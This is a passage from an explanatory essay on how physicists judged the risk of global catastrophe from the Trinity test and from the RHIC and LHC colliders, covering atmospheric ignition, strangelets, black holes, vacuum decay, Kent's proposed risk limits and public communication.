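There may have been an informal version of the threshold. In a recorded interview for Web of Stories, Teller said that postwar measurements and calculations had improved "our assurance of one in a million" to no chance at all, or "one in many trillions". If physicists at Los Alamos used "one in a million" loosely to mean "very unlikely", Compton or Buck could have turned the phrase into a threshold. However, Teller gave the interview long after Buck's figure had become famous, and he may have picked it up from her.

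If Compton did say it and meant it, Kent concludes, he regarded a real risk of about three in a million, not just an upper bound of that size, as roughly the most that was acceptable for the sake of an Allied bomb. In his own view he was then gambling, even though the air was never going to burn, and if Bethe remembered correctly, he did so without having read the calculations. But by July 1945 Compton was no longer Oppenheimer's superior. If he ever applied his limit, it was to the decision to keep developing a bomb. Nobody has shown that Groves or Oppenheimer applied it, or any other numerical limit, before the test.

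### A calculation that nobody outside could check

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, dates humanity's most dangerous period from the Trinity test in his book *The Precipice* (2020). In his study of the bomb project, he praises the scientists for taking Teller's worry seriously and assigning first-rate people to it, when other teams might have dismissed it. But he objects that their calculation got less outside review than a typical academic paper. They also wanted a particular answer, because the bomb would greatly benefit their country, and people tend to stop checking once they have the answer they want.

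Ord cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954 as evidence that such physicists could make serious errors. The Los Alamos designers expected this hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons. They assumed that lithium-7, the heavier of the two forms of lithium in its fuel, would contribute nothing, but it released more energy than the lighter form. The explosion was three times as large as predicted, spread fallout over a much larger area and caused an international incident. The designers had spent longer on this calculation than the wartime group had spent on atmospheric ignition, and they knew more about fusion. Ord thinks we should demand less than a 1 per cent chance of a major error before accepting a calculation on which everyone's life depends. Given Bravo, he is not sure that the Trinity physicists could have met that standard.

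The comparison with Bravo is only partly fair. The Trinity bomb was about a million times too weak to heat the necessary volume of air, so a threefold error would have made no difference. But the Bravo designers had also dismissed a reaction that turned out to matter. If the wartime physicists had missed some reaction in air that ignited at a far lower temperature, the volume needed could have been much smaller. Bethe had strong reasons to think that no such reaction existed. An independent physicist should have checked those reasons before the test, but none did.

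Ord suggests two remedies that would have preserved secrecy. The project could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, including the argument that even a small remaining chance of catastrophe was too much. It could also have asked a second group of atomic scientists to work on the problem separately and see whether they reached the same answer by the same route. Neither remedy would have answered his further objection that one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, had no right to decide for the rest of humanity whether the checking was thorough enough.

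### Who heard about the danger

Ellsberg held that the scientists never told the country's civilian leaders about the risk of catastrophe. Future and Cosmos makes the narrower claim that there is no record of their telling any president. Norris, who wrote the standard biography of Groves, would be well placed to correct Ellsberg, but his review does not address the point.

The claim is false of civilians in general, since Compton was a civilian, and so was Conant, who helped oversee the project from Washington and plainly knew of the idea before the test. It may well be true of Presidents Roosevelt and Truman, or of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, though a missing record doesn't prove much about a secret project where people settled a good deal by word of mouth. Teller recalled in his Web of Stories interview that Compton took the danger seriously enough to use it as a main argument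 for giving the bomb designers a separate laboratory. Compton may therefore have mentioned it to the people who approved the laboratory, but Teller doesn't say who they were.

If the president was not told about the fear, the reason also matters. Officials do not brief presidents on every worry that their experts have resolved, and if Bethe's answer was as secure as he said, there was nothing to report. Critics can reply that this worry was serious enough for Oppenheimer to take a train to Michigan because of it. Before the president let the test go ahead, officials could have told him in five minutes what the physicists had feared and how they had answered it.

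Ellsberg likes to contrast the Americans with Hitler, who did hear about a danger of this sort. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he had asked Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, whether a nuclear chain reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty, and had received no final answer. Hitler "was plainly not delighted", Speer wrote, by the thought that the Earth under his rule might become a glowing star. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that this was a factor in Hitler's decision not to go ahead.

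Speer's story doesn't show that fear of igniting the atmosphere stopped the German bomb. He published it a quarter of a century later, and it concerns runaway fission, not fusion in the air. In the passage as Ord gives it, Hitler already saw little profit in the matter, and he joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire but that he would not live to see it. Ball, in Nautilus, gives the usual explanation for why Germany built no bomb: the physicists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war, and the money and effort went into the V-2 rocket.

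### Bridgman's objection

Criticism of the gamble predates Ellsberg. In early 1946 the US Navy was preparing Operation Crossroads, a series of nuclear tests in the Pacific that included an underwater explosion. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize later that year for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe to ask whether the bomb might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought even the best mind lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen in such new territory. To an outsider, he wrote, the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked exceedingly weak.

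Bridgman feared a public backlash more than a burning ocean, which he does not seem to have expected. He worried that people would one day learn how flimsy the argument for safety had been and turn on science violently enough to destroy its freedom. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, passed the letter to Groves on 13 March. There is no clear sign that it changed the plans.

Two days later the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the article in which Bethe explained why neither air nor water could explode. He called the concern of "many thoughtful scientists" about the Navy tests "very well taken" and said that such dangers needed to be examined in great detail before any test. So a physicist with no part in Crossroads could raise an objection and read a reasoned answer in a magazine four months before its first explosion. Bridgman could not have done this before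 Trinity, because he was not supposed to know the bomb existed.

### The defence from necessity

Secrecy and haste both had a purpose. When Oppenheimer came to Michigan, he and Compton both feared that German physicists were building their own bomb. In Ball's account, they decided that they had no option but to press ahead and work out the size of the danger as they went. Even Ellsberg told The Real News Network that the belief in a German lead was plausible and swept aside nearly every moral consideration, and that he could not claim he would have felt differently.

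Fear of a German bomb is an odd reason to risk igniting the atmosphere. As Ord points out, if a fission bomb could do that, a German bomb could do it as well as an American one. Winning the race to test one would then have saved nobody. An American bomb could have helped only by ending the war before the Germans tested theirs. Compton himself wrote in his memoir that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run the risk of ignition.

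By the time of the test, there was no race with Germany. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) notes that Germany had surrendered about nine hours before the Trinity team set off 100 tons of TNT as a rehearsal on 7 May 1945. When asked why the scientists did not stop then, Ellsberg replied that they worked harder, and that many of them were later asked about it and had no good answer.

The war with Japan did give the project's leaders a reason to go ahead. Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, lists fighting that July in Borneo, Burma, China and the Philippines. He explains that the uranium bomb was reliable enough to use without a test, but enriched uranium was so scarce that the laboratory could not soon have made many more. Plutonium bombs would be available in greater numbers, but they needed a test because they worked by implosion, which was new and complicated. Bainbridge wrote that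 nobody wanted the first trial to take place over enemy territory, where a failure would have lost the element of surprise and might have let the enemy recover the plutonium. Groves later testified that Stimson had told him to save even a single day if he could.

Because the uranium bomb needed no test, cancelling Trinity would not have removed the danger, if there was one. The first nuclear explosion would have happened over Hiroshima instead. Anyone defending the test as necessary therefore has to defend the whole decision to finish and use the bomb, which is bitterly disputed. Ellsberg argues that Japan's civilian leaders were ready to surrender if they could keep the emperor, and that the American government delayed offering this because it was waiting for the bomb. Carr thinks that the bombs helped to break the Japanese government's will to fight. As Ellsberg himself says, the scientists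 knew nothing of the Japanese discussions. Anyone who judges them by what they could justifiably believe about the atmosphere should judge them by the same standard about the war, and in July 1945 they could see that Japan was still fighting hard.

The exact date is harder to defend. Carr writes that the project's leaders thought Truman needed to know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. That may be a sound diplomatic reason to hurry, but it is a poor reason not to check fully whether the test could wipe out humanity, if anybody in charge thought that question was still open.

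Even if wartime necessity excuses the test, it doesn't excuse the lack of a second opinion on Konopinski's argument. The project could not have waited until the 1950s for measurements of nitrogen fusion, but it had three years between Teller's question and the test. It employed many able physicists, including a group at Chicago independent-minded enough to write a report against using the bomb on Japan without warning. A few of them could have spent some weeks looking for flaws in the argument without delaying the test.

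Another defence of the test is that somebody else would have tested a bomb anyway. This defence is stronger here than it would be for most dangers. Whether a fission bomb could ignite the atmosphere was a fixed fact, so one explosion by anybody would have settled it. If a Soviet test was bound to follow, Trinity could only have made a catastrophe happen sooner, without making it more likely.

This argument holds only if nobody would have learned anything in the meantime. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, using secrets that spies had taken from Los Alamos. Without an American project to copy, it would probably have needed longer. In four or more years of peace, physicists in several countries could have worked through the problem openly. If they had found a real danger, Stalin would have had as much reason to hold back as Truman, because the fire would have killed him too.

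## The case that the colliders were safe because nature runs the same collisions

Nobody had seen anything like the Trinity explosion before July 1945, so the physicists who vouched for it had only their calculations. Physicists defending the colliders also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which are nuclei from space, have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, some with far more energy than any machine can supply. The defenders argued that if collisions of this kind could destroy a planet, they would have done so long ago.

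When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, most of its energy carries the debris forward. A proton from space therefore needs about 100,000 TeV (a TeV is a trillion electronvolts) to match the 14 TeV of the LHC's planned head-on collisions. Ellis and colleagues calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least that energy have struck the Earth since it formed. They expected each of the LHC's two main detectors to record about 10¹⁷ collisions. On these figures, the equivalent of the whole LHC programme has occurred naturally about 100,000 times on the Earth, a billion times on the Sun and 10³¹ times in the visible universe. If the cosmic rays were all iron nuclei instead of protons, the counts would fall by a factor of about 56, which would still leave the equivalent of nearly 2,000 programmes on the Earth.

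CERN's *The LHC demystified or how to dispel misconceptions about the accelerator* gives a simple version of this argument, pointing out that the Earth has apparently come to no harm from any tiny black holes that cosmic rays have made. But this version does not account for how fast the new particles move. Whatever a cosmic ray makes when it hits something at rest flies on at nearly the speed of light, whereas the two beams in a collider cancel each other's motion, so a new particle may emerge slowly and stay in the Earth. Particles that pass straight through the Earth could leave it unharmed even if one that stayed would be dangerous. This difference does not affect the argument about the vacuum, but for strangelets and black holes physicists had to look beyond the Earth.

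### Collapse of the vacuum

The astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked in *Nature* in 1983 whether a future accelerator could trigger the collapse of the vacuum. Hut recalls in *Vacuum Stability* that they found no need to worry, because many pairs of the most energetic cosmic rays have already collided with each other at energies of up to 100 million TeV, about seven million times the energy of an LHC collision.

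The speed of the debris doesn't matter for vacuum decay, because a bubble of new vacuum would grow at the speed of light whatever started it. If one had formed anywhere in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us, it would have reached us too.

Jaffe and colleagues updated the count for heavy nuclei, in case these were better at triggering the change than protons. They found that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above had occurred in our past light cone. They expected RHIC to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would destroy the vacuum. Among cosmic rays, nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron, so collisions between two of them are ten billion times rarer. Counting only those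 collisions weakens the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Nobody had measured the abundance of such heavy nuclei at these energies, but the bound would have stayed tiny even if the estimate were wrong by many powers of ten. The bound depends on treating our own survival as evidence, which some philosophers dispute.

### What a dangerous strangelet would need

Ordinary matter consists of two kinds of quark, up and down. Identical quarks cannot share the same state, so packing many of them together forces some into high-energy states. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier but provides more low-energy states. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter with roughly equal numbers of all three might be more stable than ordinary nuclei.

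A negatively charged lump of such matter would attract a nucleus and absorb it. This would make the lump positive, but it might then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another nucleus. Dar and colleagues calculated that once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram it would sink to the centre of the Earth. If the process ran to its end, it would leave a ball about 100 metres in radius. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier to this growth once it had begun. Their case for safety was that it could not begin, because four conditions would all have to hold:

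1. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk without outside pressure. Theory makes this unlikely but cannot exclude it, and nobody has found any such matter.
2. Very small lumps would have to last for at least about a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to come to rest. Only small lumps could come out of a collision, but they have proportionately more surface, which makes them less stable, as it does light nuclei.
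3. The most stable form would have to be negative. Equal numbers of the three quarks would have no net charge, but the strange quark's extra mass should make it scarcer and the lump positive. Stronger forces between the quarks could reverse this, but they would also tend to push the lump apart.
4. A collision would have to make one. Strangelets would be cold and loosely bound, while the collisions reach temperatures of over a trillion degrees. Physicists compared this to making an ice cube in a furnace.

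A positively charged strangelet would surround itself with electrons and behave like an unusually heavy atom. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that one that decayed quickly would also be harmless.

Jaffe and colleagues estimated how likely the fourth condition was to be met. They considered a strangelet with the mass of about 20 protons and a charge of minus one, which would need 22 strange quarks. Earlier experiments had shown that each extra proton or neutron in a cluster makes it about 50 times rarer. They estimated that each strange quark would make it another five times rarer. On these assumptions, RHIC would make one such strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions, a chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over its planned life. They thought this was a generous overestimate because it assumed that a cluster of ordinary particles would always turn into a strangelet.

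They also argued that higher energy makes strangelets less likely to form, because the debris is hotter and the protons and neutrons are more thinly spread. On this view, the older, lower-energy machines at Brookhaven and CERN were more likely than RHIC to make one. Searches at those machines had found none, but they covered too few collisions to show on their own that RHIC was safe.

### From the Moon to exploding stars

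Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon as evidence that did not depend on quark theory. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike the iron in its soil directly. Over five billion years, about 10²⁸ iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei there with at least the energy of the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), Brookhaven's older accelerator, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

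The gap in the simple argument matters because a fast strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei in the lunar soil before it stopped. Only one that emerged almost at rest relative to the Moon would survive. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that a small share would emerge that slowly, since known particles show a gradual spread of speeds, and they divided their count by a million to allow for the strangelets that would break up.

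Dar and colleagues thought it safer to assume that all strangelets emerge at rest relative to the centre of the collision. In that case, every strangelet made on the Moon would be moving too fast to survive, so the Moon's survival would not show that colliders were safe. They instead used collisions in deep space, where two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy sometimes meet almost head-on, much as particles do in a collider.

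A strangelet from such a collision would slow down in the thin gas between the stars and eventually become part of a new star. Let *p* be the chance that one gold collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that an average star would then contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* of them. Each affected star would turn into strange matter and release more energy than a supernova. A galaxy like ours has about 25 billion stars and at most about five supernovae per thousand years. If strangelets caused no more than half of these, *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying this limit by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives the bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years.

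The bounds vary enormously with the assumptions:

| Evidence | Main assumptions | Upper bound for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron is as good as gold at making strangelets, and AGS energy is enough | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Moon | Iron is as good as gold, but only at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ |
| Moon | One nucleus must be as heavy as gold, and AGS energy is enough | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Moon | One nucleus must be as heavy as gold, at RHIC's energy | 1, which excludes nothing |
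| Supernovae | Both nuclei must be as heavy as gold, at RHIC's energy; stars burn up quickly | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Supernovae | As above, but strangelets consume stars very slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Supernovae, recalculated by Jaffe and colleagues | Iron is as good as gold, and AGS energy is enough | 10⁻²¹ |

The Moon figures come from the revised review of 2000. Kent points out that the bounds in the first version were ten times weaker, and that the reviewers still described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They removed that phrase after he objected. He also corrected Dar and colleagues, who had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their upper bound on the probability of disaster grows with every year of running and reaches 1 after 500 million years, so it doesn't rule out a high chance of disaster within that time.

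The supernova argument has a loophole too. A strangelet might last long enough to start absorbing the Earth but decay in space long before a star could form around it. The Moon argument avoids this problem because a strangelet in lunar soil would find matter to absorb at once. To escape both arguments, a dangerous strangelet would have to emerge only at low speed and last between a ten-millionth of a second and the millions of years a star takes to form.

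Jaffe and colleagues thought this contrived, but conceded that it left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. They replied that they did not consider the astronomical evidence central, although Kent notes that the first version of their review had suggested it was reassuring enough on its own. They also argued, fairly, that a gap in this evidence does not make a strangelet any easier to produce. Kent (2000) sets out the loopholes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, but accepts that they do not affect the theoretical arguments. Still, the loopholes mean that the safety case for RHIC relied more on quark theory than the slogan about nature's own collisions suggested.

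The supernova argument was much weaker for the LHC's lead collisions. Cosmic rays with 30 times RHIC's energy are so rare that the safety margin shrinks by a factor of about 53,000. Over ten years of similar running, the argument would limit the risk of catastrophe only to about 1 in 1,000. Dar and colleagues recommended finding better limits.

RHIC supplied better evidence. By 2008 its detectors had shown that collisions produce particles in almost exactly the proportions expected from a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues used these proportions to estimate the chance that the LHC's lead collisions would ever produce even an ordinary nucleus with a total of ten protons and neutrons. They got about 10⁻¹³ for the whole programme, and a strangelet of that size should be even harder to make. Experiments with copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, fitted the same pattern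 and showed a spread of speeds at least as wide as the Moon argument had assumed. These results strengthened the case for the LHC, but they could not have justified switching on RHIC because they came from running it.

### Black holes that fail to evaporate

A black hole forms when enough mass occupies a small enough space. Jaffe and colleagues compared the gravity of a RHIC collision with the strength needed to form a black hole, assuming that all the energy of two gold nuclei was packed into a region far smaller than a proton. They calculated a ratio of 10⁻²², while a black hole needs a ratio of 1. The inputs they list give about 3 × 10⁻³³, so their error overstated the strength of gravity.

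This argument assumes that gravity behaves at tiny distances as it does at large ones. Some theories add extra dimensions of space, curled up too small to see, that make gravity much stronger at short range. According to Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*, the physicist Steven Giddings pointed out in 2002 that the LHC might make microscopic black holes after all if such theories are right.

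CERN's first safety group accepted this possibility in 2003, but said the black holes would evaporate. Stephen Hawking had shown in the 1970s that black holes should give off radiation and lose mass, and black holes this small would last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Nobody has observed this radiation directly, and a few physicists questioned whether it always occurs. Defenders also expected the black holes to decay because, in quantum mechanics, an object made by colliding two quarks can normally turn back into the same kinds of particle, and nothing about these black holes would prevent that.

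Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if the black holes were stable after all. Quarks carry electric charge, so most of the black holes would start out charged. Matter slows a charged object in a well-understood way, whatever is inside it. The Earth would stop charged black holes with masses of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop far heavier ones. Cosmic rays would therefore have left many black holes in both the Earth and the Sun, yet both have survived.

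That leaves black holes that lose their charge but do not evaporate. Losing charge and evaporating depend on similar quantum effects, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which one happened without the other. They still considered this case because a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth and the Sun, so their survival does not show that a slower one would be harmless. Most of those made by the LHC would also escape into space, but some might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold.

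How fast a trapped black hole grew would depend on the extra dimensions. It would grow quickly only while the distance from which it pulled in matter was shorter than the distance beyond which gravity has its ordinary strength. If space-time has eight or more dimensions, including time, that second distance is so small that the black hole would take around 100 billion years to consume the Earth. With seven dimensions it would take at least 6 billion years, which is longer than the Sun will leave the Earth habitable and perhaps longer than it will leave the Earth intact. With six it could take only tens of thousands of years, and with five even less.

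For fast-moving black holes, Giddings and Mangano looked at white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack roughly the Sun's mass into a body the size of the Earth. White dwarfs are dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole moving at nearly the speed of light. Such a black hole would destroy the star within a few thousand years if there were five or six dimensions, and within about 80 million years if there were seven. Yet astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

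A suitable white dwarf must have a weak magnetic field, because a strong one makes cosmic rays lose energy before they reach the surface. Giddings and Mangano listed eight with weak fields and about the right mass. One of them, WD1236-495, has 1.1 times the Sun's mass and is at least about a billion years old. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the assumption least favourable to safety. For example, they assumed that black holes grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. They also allowed that cosmic rays might consist entirely of iron nuclei, which would produce fewer black holes. Even with these assumptions, a suitable star would collect more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years.

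If gravity returns to normal within about 20 billionths of a metre, black holes grow too slowly to threaten the Earth during the Sun's lifetime. If it returns to normal only beyond about 1.5 billionths of a metre, white dwarfs should have vanished. These ranges overlap, so the two halves of the argument cover every possible distance. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide a further check, but it is less secure because it depends on what the most energetic cosmic rays are made of.

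*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that physicists kept abandoning one safety argument for another. The history supports part of this complaint. In 1999 physicists argued that colliders were too weak to make black holes, in 2003 that the black holes would evaporate, and in 2008 that any danger would already have shown up in white dwarfs. But the 2008 work did not abandon the evaporation argument. It added a separate reason for safety that would hold even if black holes did not evaporate, which is what a critic of the 2003 report should have wanted. However, this reason came after engineers had built most of the machine.

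### "No risk" instead of a number

Ellis and colleagues, who included Mangano, adopted these results and gave no overall probability of disaster. They used a similar argument to dismiss the risk from magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that might break up protons. The Earth would have stopped any monopoles that cosmic rays made, and it has survived. Robert Aymar, CERN's director-general, said the laboratory had now "fulfilled every safety and environmental evaluation necessary", according to Physics World.

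Physicists had a reason for stating their conclusion in words rather than as a number. Like Bethe, they thought the catastrophe could not happen, and they had no series of trials from which to calculate how often such a judgement is wrong. They could calculate only upper bounds, which depended less on the danger itself than on how strange a hypothesis they were willing to consider. In an extreme example from Dar and colleagues, their supernova argument would fail if strangelets were stable only up to about the mass of the Earth, because one could then sit undetected in a star's core. This would require the constants of nature to have the right values to about one part in 10⁴⁹. Someone can always propose such a coincidence, and Jaffe and colleagues wrote that no limit was possible if one allowed "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions".

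A claim of "no risk" expresses complete confidence in the physics but doesn't explain what justifies it. John Ellis told Cartlidge that the reviews were "a foregone conclusion", but that the public had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate safety. He meant that the same cosmic-ray argument answered each new speculation. The remark is unlikely to have reassured Kent, who wanted independent experts to assess such experiments before anyone built them.

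Neither machine has produced any sign of the feared events. Cartlidge reported in 2010 that RHIC had made no detectable strangelets in its first decade. By then the LHC had collided protons at only 2.36 TeV, but it reached 13 TeV in 2015 and 13.6 TeV in 2022, close to the energy the reviewers had considered. Its physicists have searched for the burst of particles an evaporating black hole would leave and found none.

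A larger collider would reopen part of the question. Cosmic rays energetic enough to match a 100 TeV collider exist, but they are a few thousand times rarer than those that match the LHC. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the white-dwarf and neutron-star analysis for such a collider and ruled out stable black holes that carry a charge. Neutral black holes would be hard to rule out, as they were for the LHC. Plans for a successor at CERN have reached the feasibility stage, with the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* published in 2025.

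## The case that a small calculated chance of catastrophe was still too large

Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, compared the risk bounds published for RHIC with the limits that governments set for other dangers, such as buried nuclear waste, in a paper that CERN helped to fund. The physicists who vouched for RHIC had compared its collisions with those on the Moon and in deep space, but had not made this comparison. Kent asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may proceed, and concluded that the published bounds on dangerous strangelets were by themselves far too weak to justify running RHIC. He left aside the theoretical arguments that such strangelets could not exist or form, and he did not claim that RHIC was dangerous.

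### From a small probability to 120 deaths

Dar and colleagues' main bound on the chance of a strangelet disaster was 2 in 100 million. That risk is trivial to any one person, about the chance that a shark will kill a typical American in a given year. But the disaster would kill everyone, so in a population of six billion the bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The most conservative bound in the revised review by Jaffe and colleagues, 1 in 100,000, allowed 60,000 expected deaths. Their strongest Moon bound allowed about an eighth of an expected death, which is negligible only if we would also dismiss a one in eight chance of killing somebody.

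Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. As a forecast it would be, since nobody expected 120 people to die. Kent defended the multiplication as a way of measuring how bad the gamble was, using two common assumptions from risk analysis. One is that a gamble with lives is at least as bad as its average result. People show a similar caution about money when they buy insurance, even though the insurer expects to profit. The other is that killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one. If C(N) is the cost of N deaths and p is the chance of causing them, then

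cost of the gamble ≥ p × C(N) ≥ p × N × C(1).

With p at 2 in 100 million and N at six billion, the last term is 120 times the cost of one death.

Kent then supposed that RHIC was certain to kill a fixed number of people, perhaps through a radiation hazard. He guessed that most people would tolerate fewer than about ten deaths, and thought it clear that the machine would never have won political approval at 120. He had no survey to support this, but it is hard to disagree with him about pure research. Governments approve motorways knowing that more than 120 people will die on them, but most of the people at risk are using the road.

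### From nuclear waste to one in a million billion

Kent took an official limit from the National Radiological Protection Board, which advised the British government on radiation. Its 1992 rules for burying solid nuclear waste covered the people most at risk from a site, typically a few to a few hundred. Their risk of serious harm had to stay below 1 in 100,000 a year, and operators had to keep reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. Kent noted that the accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people.

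He read this policy as limiting the chance of killing about five people to one in a million per year. Six billion deaths are 1.2 billion times as many, so the chance must be 1.2 billion times smaller to keep expected deaths the same. That gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year, which he rounded to 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion.

This calculation treats the death of everyone as exactly 1.2 billion times as bad as the death of five people. A risk-averse person, who thinks one enormous loss is worse than many small losses with the same total, will want a lower limit. Kent therefore wrote that an acceptable bound should be much smaller than 10⁻¹⁵.

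Counting future generations lowers the limit again. Kent supposed that ten billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, each for about a century. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the number alive at once, and lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. The Board's rules gave some support for counting these people, since they required at least as much protection for people living in the future as for those alive now. But the rules concerned people who will exist and might be harmed, and a catastrophe would prevent these future people from ever being born. Kent conceded that it is hard to say who bears that loss. He suggested that readers test their view by asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone.

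### Why limits for single deaths do not scale simply

American regulators use similar figures. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act against private companies when the chance of killing a single person reaches one in a million. The article contrasts this with the Department of Energy, whose laboratory started RHIC after one model had put the risk of destroying the Earth at no more than 1 in 10,000. The Environmental Law Institute compares Dar and colleagues' bound with the risk goal for toxic sites cleaned up under the federal Superfund programme, and adds that a collider would endanger vastly more people.

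These comparisons mix two kinds of limit. A rule about a single death limits the risk to each exposed person. RHIC easily meets that rule, because Dar and colleagues' bound works out at 2 in a billion a year for each person on Earth, 500 times below one in a million. RHIC fails only if the rule limits the total number of expected deaths, which is how Kent applied it when he started from five deaths. The Board would have set the same limit for an exposed group of 300, and starting from 300 deaths gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, about 60 times looser. Kent's figure of 10⁻¹⁵ therefore depends partly on his choice of starting point.

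Nevertheless, applying the individual limit unchanged would be absurd, because it would treat a one in a million chance of killing everyone as no worse than the same chance of killing five people who live near a waste site. After a local accident, the survivors can compensate the families, find the cause and close the site. None of this is possible after an accident that kills everyone. A limit for global catastrophe should therefore be much stricter, but nobody can work out how much stricter from the rules for nuclear waste.

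### "A comfortable margin of error"

The first version of the RHIC review, from October 1999, based its reassurance on a calculation that did not support it. Jaffe and colleagues supposed that RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet in its lifetime, and calculated how many the Moon would have collected if strangelets formed that easily. They got about 10,000 under one set of assumptions and 50,000 under another. Because the Moon has survived, they wrote that these cases left "a comfortable margin of error".

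But the Moon's survival rules out only a high probability of disaster. If RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a dangerous strangelet, the expected number on the Moon would fall from 10,000 to one, and the Moon would have had about a 37 per cent chance of escaping. Its survival would not be surprising even at that level of risk, which amounts to 600,000 expected deaths. In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed that the reviewers had missed this step. At the usual scientific standard of 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the risk would be three times higher.

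When the reviewers withdrew the phrase after Kent's objection, they also dropped their closing claim that cosmic rays gave "ample reassurance" and relied on theory instead. The revision is dated 19 May 2000, shortly before the experiment began that summer. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven neither sought authorisation again nor told the press that its argument had changed, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected review. He accepted that relying on theory alone might be defensible, but pointed out that the laboratory had originally given the public a different argument.

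Brookhaven later upgraded RHIC and extended its programme. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, it did so without any new safety assessment.

### How physicists spoke to the public

Calogero (2001) wrote in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* that he was not seriously worried about RHIC but was disturbed by how his colleagues talked about the risk. He was an Italian physicist who had led Pugwash, an international group of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. Most of the colleagues he consulted seemed to care more about how their words would affect the public than about objectivity. Some joked about the risk, yet insisted that biologists who manipulated genes needed outside oversight because the dangers there were real. He also complained that *Nature* had rejected Dar and colleagues' paper as of too little general interest, then printed a reassuring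 commentary on the subject.

Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999) reported that in July 1999 Brookhaven responded to an alarming newspaper article with a press release saying there was "no chance" of disaster. The laboratory's reviewers did not publish their review until three months later.

Physicists had handled an earlier scare in private. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes fears in the 1970s that the Bevalac, an accelerator at Berkeley, might make an abnormally dense form of nuclear matter that would swallow the Earth. The laboratory had already been colliding light nuclei for several years when a committee met in January 1978 to consider the danger. After a day and a half, the committee unanimously concluded that there was none, partly because cosmic rays had not destroyed the Moon. The laboratory then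 went ahead with heavier nuclei. The committee's one-page report never circulated widely, and the director's office could not find a copy when Kapusta asked for one.

Calogero understood why physicists avoided candour. Only a flat denial will calm people who fear the end of the world, but a careful scientist can rarely give one. Kapusta cites a physicist whom the *Sunday Times* quoted in 1999 as saying that any risk was "astonishingly unlikely" but that he could not prove it. This was honest, but Kapusta doubted that it would comfort a worried reader. (The physicist later said that the paper had misquoted him.)

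Calogero still thought it was dangerous to manage what the public heard. He argued that muted debate lets mistakes survive, and that people who catch scientists shading the truth will stop believing them even when they are right. The RHIC review supports his point about mistakes, because the reviewers withdrew the faulty passages only after open criticism. But he weakened his case by accepting that public relations staff could play down dangers to some extent as long as scientists did not. The public has no reason to expect less honesty from a laboratory's press releases than from its scientific papers.

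### Weighing the risk against the benefits

Kent's limits leave out an experiment's possible benefits. Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, tried to include them in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), and Parson's *The Big One* (2007) sets out the calculation. Posner valued RHIC's benefits at $250 million a year. Over ten years, after subtracting costs of $1.7 billion, he estimated a net benefit of about $400 million.

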